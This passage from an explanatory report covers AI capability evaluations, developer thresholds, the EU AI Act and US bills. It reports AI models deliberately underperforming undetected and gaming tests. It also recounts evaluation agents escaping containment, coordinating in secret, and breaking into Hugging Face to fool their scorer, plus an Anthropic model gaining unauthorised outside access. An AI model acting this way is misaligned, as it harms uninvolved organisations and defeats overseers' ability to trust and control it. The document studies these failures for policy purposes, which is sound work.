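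For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The review gave two reasons why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some of them had results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

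The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 2.4 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 level, and in May 3.6 times as many. But the companies in Project Glasswing were suddenly spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program whose code many people and tools had already checked. Epoch AI thought the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

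An outside test supported Anthropic's claims about multi-step attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement in its simulations of these attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at one simulated attack that no other model had completed.

Many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix after a flaw becomes public, so a model that quickly turns known flaws into exploits is dangerous even if it never finds a new one. The case for restricting the model therefore did not depend on the disputed part of the evidence. But the restriction could delay this danger only for a limited time. Five months after the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but limited who could use it for advanced hacking.

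### Three objections to the tests

A test result applies to a model with the tools and computing time it had during the test. Somebody may later get more out of the same model by writing better software to guide it or spending more on computing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do. Google therefore sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the actual danger threshold. Raman and colleagues also recommend wide margins of safety. Such margins are sensible, but choosing the right width requires a forecast of how fast methods for drawing out abilities will improve. A company can retest a closed model and tighten its restrictions, but it cannot tighten restrictions on copies of an open-weight model.

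A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot guarantee it will always be able to make its safety case, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra managed to do badly on purpose without its monitors noticing when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI notes that Astra was acting under instruction, and that it broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in other tests.

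Deliberate underperformance casts doubt on low scores but not on high ones, because a model that builds a working exploit for a new flaw must have the ability to do so. But companies use low scores for reassurance. Retraining a model on the tested skill may overcome some underperformance, since the training rewards success. Underperformance is harder to overcome in tests of tendencies, because a model that recognised a trap could avoid it. Astra's clean record in the simulated network is therefore weaker evidence than its perfect score on ExploitBench.

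Finally, developers mostly evaluate their own models, and they have money at stake in the result. A company might play down an ability so that it can release a model, or exaggerate it for publicity, as critics suspected Anthropic of doing. Tests by government institutes partly address this problem. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial that OpenAI began in November 2026, in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models and monitoring. These assessors can see much more than outsiders can, but OpenAI still decides whom to let in. Some governments have begun to require evaluation by law.

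### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a capability evaluation at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks by themselves. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model noted for its persistence. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but hundreds got out and broke into Hugging Face.

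OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

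Many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym includes flaws that nobody can exploit as required. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got each answer and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check for cheating.

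OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

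To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without their usual safeguards and gave some of them far more computing time than its customers can buy. These conditions also made the test dangerous. Frisch and Peierls could estimate the power of an atomic bomb without setting one off, and biologists can study mirror molecules without making a mirror cell. But evaluators can measure an AI model's abilities only by letting the model use them, so they need containment stronger than the model, and monitoring in case the containment fails.

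ExploitGym was designed to score how well a single agent could exploit known flaws. Its most important results were accidental and would not have appeared in that score. They showed that agents could organise themselves in large groups and break into a real company, and that they would do so without being asked.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its test environments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring system, which should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Monitored work requires roughly 20 percent more computation.

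The investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but not fully independent. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they considered that too harsh a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They had more than a thousand very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

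### Three developers' thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish capability thresholds, but each company's thresholds trigger different things. The table lists some from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google's framework of April 2026 and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explains the thresholds OpenAI has used since April 2025.

| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers |
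|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google | Tracked level: a significant risk, below the critical level | Assessment and precautions in proportion to the risk |
| Google | Critical level: the fewest abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a known route | Protection of the weights against theft, and a reasoned safety case before outside release |
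| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Filters, vetted access to unfiltered versions, and security controls |
| Anthropic | The model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | The same protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers on detection and response |
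| Anthropic | The model could replace all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | Logs of all critical AI development, research into stronger security, and outside review |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is close to Anthropic's first one, since both depend on whether a model would help people with little expertise make known weapons. All three companies have to interpret words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Two companies could test the same model, get the same scores and disagree about whether it had reached a threshold.

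The companies also differ in what they promise to do if their competitors are less careful. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever others did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to make commitments it would not keep.

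Google's framework similarly allows its assessors to consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections, in which case releasing Google's own model would add little risk. OpenAI reasoned the same way about gpt-oss. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but it means the precautions a threshold triggers can depend partly on what the least careful competitor has released.

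The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in thresholds that take effect at release. The harm came from a test inside OpenAI, which had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating required safeguards before public release but not during development. Google's misuse rules have a similar gap because, apart from protecting the weights, they require precautions only before outside release. In August OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release.

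## The European Union's AI Act, from intended purpose to capability

Companies can rewrite capability thresholds they set for themselves, but the European Union put thresholds into law with its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in June 2024. Most regulators elsewhere had relied on ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The Act began as a law based on the intended purpose of products. Lawmakers added rules based on capability after they found that general-purpose models didn't fit that approach.

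### A law modelled on product safety

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. It followed European rules for products such as toys and lifts, which require makers to state what a product is for and show that it is safe for that use. The draft likewise sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed others as high-risk, including sorting job applications, marking exams and judging who gets credit, and required makers to test and document systems meant for them. Chatbot makers had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with a machine, and most other systems faced no new requirements.

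The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) keeps this scheme for AI systems. It defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", based on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider's description therefore largely determines which rules apply.

The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Makers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse. But a system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, so these rules never require the maker of a product with a harmless purpose to consider misuse, however dangerous it might be.

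### A chatbot that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells a language model for writing text, and an employer pastes in 200 job applications and asks for the best ten. A program sold for screening applicants would be high-risk, but the language model is not. Lawmakers could exempt the model, which would leave a large loophole. They could treat it as high-risk for every use on the Act's list, so its maker would also have to show that it was safe for marking exams and checking travellers at borders. Or they could make the employer responsible, though the employer can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

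A compromise text among EU governments in November 2021 largely exempted general-purpose systems from the AI Act. By December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments wanted to apply high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023, preferring to let developers regulate themselves, and negotiators reached a deal in December.

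Under the final Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties, so the employer in the example might have to meet them. The model's developer also has to supply documentation to companies that build on the model. This is a sensible rule for businesses that repurpose a model openly, but it does nothing about somebody who uses the same model to plan a poisoning, since that person is unlikely to comply.

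The Act regulates developers of general-purpose models regardless of what the models are for. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

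### High-impact capabilities

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", according to the definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

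This definition ranks models against each other. A model that equalled the best in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026 because newer models are better. Yet anyone with the older model's weights can do at least as much harm with it as before. The thresholds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use avoid this problem because they describe an ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model counts as having systemic risk if technical tests show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

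### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the computation used to train a language model with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model uses about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

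Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The result is nearly four times the threshold. A developer can check such an estimate using the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

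Regulators like this measure because it is available early. Developers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, and the Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. Deliberate underperformance on a test doesn't change how much computation went into a model, so the measure is hard to fake in that respect. Large training runs are expensive and rare, like the enrichment plants that Lilienthal's board wanted to control in 1946, so the rule doesn't affect most small developers. Models trained with more computation have also generally been more capable.

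Training computation is only a loose guide to capability, though. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is built on a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only about 37 billion are used for each token. DeepSeek trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. R1 nevertheless scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. The Act also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data, but these probably did not bring R1 up to the threshold.

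A fixed computation threshold becomes less useful every year as training methods improve and chips get cheaper. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies exceed the threshold with models whose abilities have become ordinary.

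The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations also leaves out the computation done when a model is used. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million-token attempt with a model the size of R1 takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. A thousand attempts can make an unlikely success almost certain, yet together they take less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation in the threshold.

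Specialised programs also fall outside these rules. The drug-discovery program that proposed poisons in 2022 needed very little computation and wasn't a general-purpose model.

Retraining raises a similar difficulty. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Training an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The cut-off spares thousands of businesses that make small changes from these duties, but the original developer then has to work out in advance what other people could turn the model into, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

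Training computation is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but it is poor evidence of what the tests would find. A model below the threshold has therefore not been shown to be safe.

### Ways around the number

Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it, without a new law, when better algorithms and hardware make that necessary. As of late July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

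The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests, how well it learns new tasks, how independently it can act and which tools it can use
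- how many businesses and individuals use it, with a large impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

How independently a model can act and which tools it can use affect what somebody could make it do. The number of users matters much more for failures, since one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of companies at once, than for deliberate misuse, which may need only one user. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but must provide the evidence.

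### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act gives little detail on how to evaluate a model. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the Act's requirements in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

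Signatories first identify risks. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks. They then write scenarios describing how the model could lead to each kind of harm.

The next task is to set out the paths by which misuse of the model could lead to harm. In an attack on a hospital, for example, somebody has to find a flaw in its software, write an exploit, avoid the security staff and lock the patient records. If few people could write the exploit before, a model that can write it removes the main obstacle.

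The code's rules on elicitation are unusually demanding. Testers must use the best available methods, at least match what the attackers in the scenario could realistically do, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Signatories therefore have to state what attackers they assume and test the model accordingly.

Signatories then estimate, in words or numbers, how likely and how severe the harm would be. This step requires a forecast about attackers, which testing the model cannot provide. Signatories compare the estimate with risk tiers they defined beforehand, mainly by measurable capabilities, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead. Because signatories write their own tiers, the code does not settle disagreements over where a threshold should be.

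The code normally requires outside evaluators too, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find anyone qualified. Signatories report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also run lighter tests at set points during development, which helps address dangers that appear before release.

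### What applies in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake this for a general pause. The rules for general-purpose models kept their dates, as the timetable shows. The timetable draws on the regulation, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

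| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most rules on disclosing AI-made content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
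| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

The new bans make the Act's rules for systems depend less on intended purpose. According to the regulation's preamble, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatably make them, unless the latter has reasonable safeguards against misuse. This rule covers a general image generator even if its maker advertises it for designing posters. The preamble adds that companies may still develop the technical ability to make images, so the ban applies to a capability supplied without adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must withstand foreseeable workarounds that need no "significant technical modification", so they need not stop someone who retrains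 the system.

Elsewhere, the regulation relies on intended purpose more than before. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of a product, and according to the preamble, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce a danger. This reduces the regulatory burden on companies that build AI into machines for convenience, but a convenience feature can still hurt somebody when it fails.

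### Requests for information, but no fines

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendment's preamble calls for adequate staff and money but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

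The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks before those powers began. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act as a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". That would work for a model on its developer's servers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have already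 downloaded.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office's requests to the companies covered the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

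Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks that arise from development. The Commission's case is probably stronger for a model already on sale than for the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face attack. If the exemption covers both, the strictest European rules would apply only after the stage at which the harm occurred.

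By 5 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine against a developer under the rules for general-purpose models. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against the two companies and might open them in December or January.

### A US definition based on what a model could enable

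The United States adopted a capability definition before the EU finished its law. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

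Under the order, a model met the definition because of what it could be made to do, even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous abilities. The order was clearer on this point than the European law.

In practice, the order also relied on a compute threshold. Until officials wrote a technical definition, companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The largest Llama 3.1 model would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³, because a specialised model can be dangerous with much less training. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results, but the order gave officials no general power to stop a release.

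President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can end an executive order with a signature, but the EU had to pass a regulation to postpone its rules by 16 months.

The US government later returned to testing. In 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced new AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a reported vulnerability. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that officials were apparently caught by surprise, used powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Even if the decision about Fable was right, this is a good argument for a law, because without one, officials who find a dangerous model will use whatever powers they have.

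### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals for such a law, none of which had passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

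Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The definition covered harm from developing, storing or releasing a model. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, that version applied to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed additional duties on those that spend the most. Much like Biden's order, it combined a description of the harm with a count of operations.

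Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Under the European rules, by contrast, a developer can release a model without permission, and the Commission can intervene if it finds a problem. Prior approval gives the public more protection against irreversible harm, but the regulator's mistakes would hurt developers more, because a slow or overcautious office could hold back useful models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

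The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that failed to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The government could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties, incident reports and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

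Testing before internal use would catch some dangers that release rules miss, though government evaluators would need strong containment for their own tests. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. OpenAI released Astra, which it judged to be over its highest threshold for hacking, less than three months after its GPT-5.6 Sol agents attacked Hugging Face.
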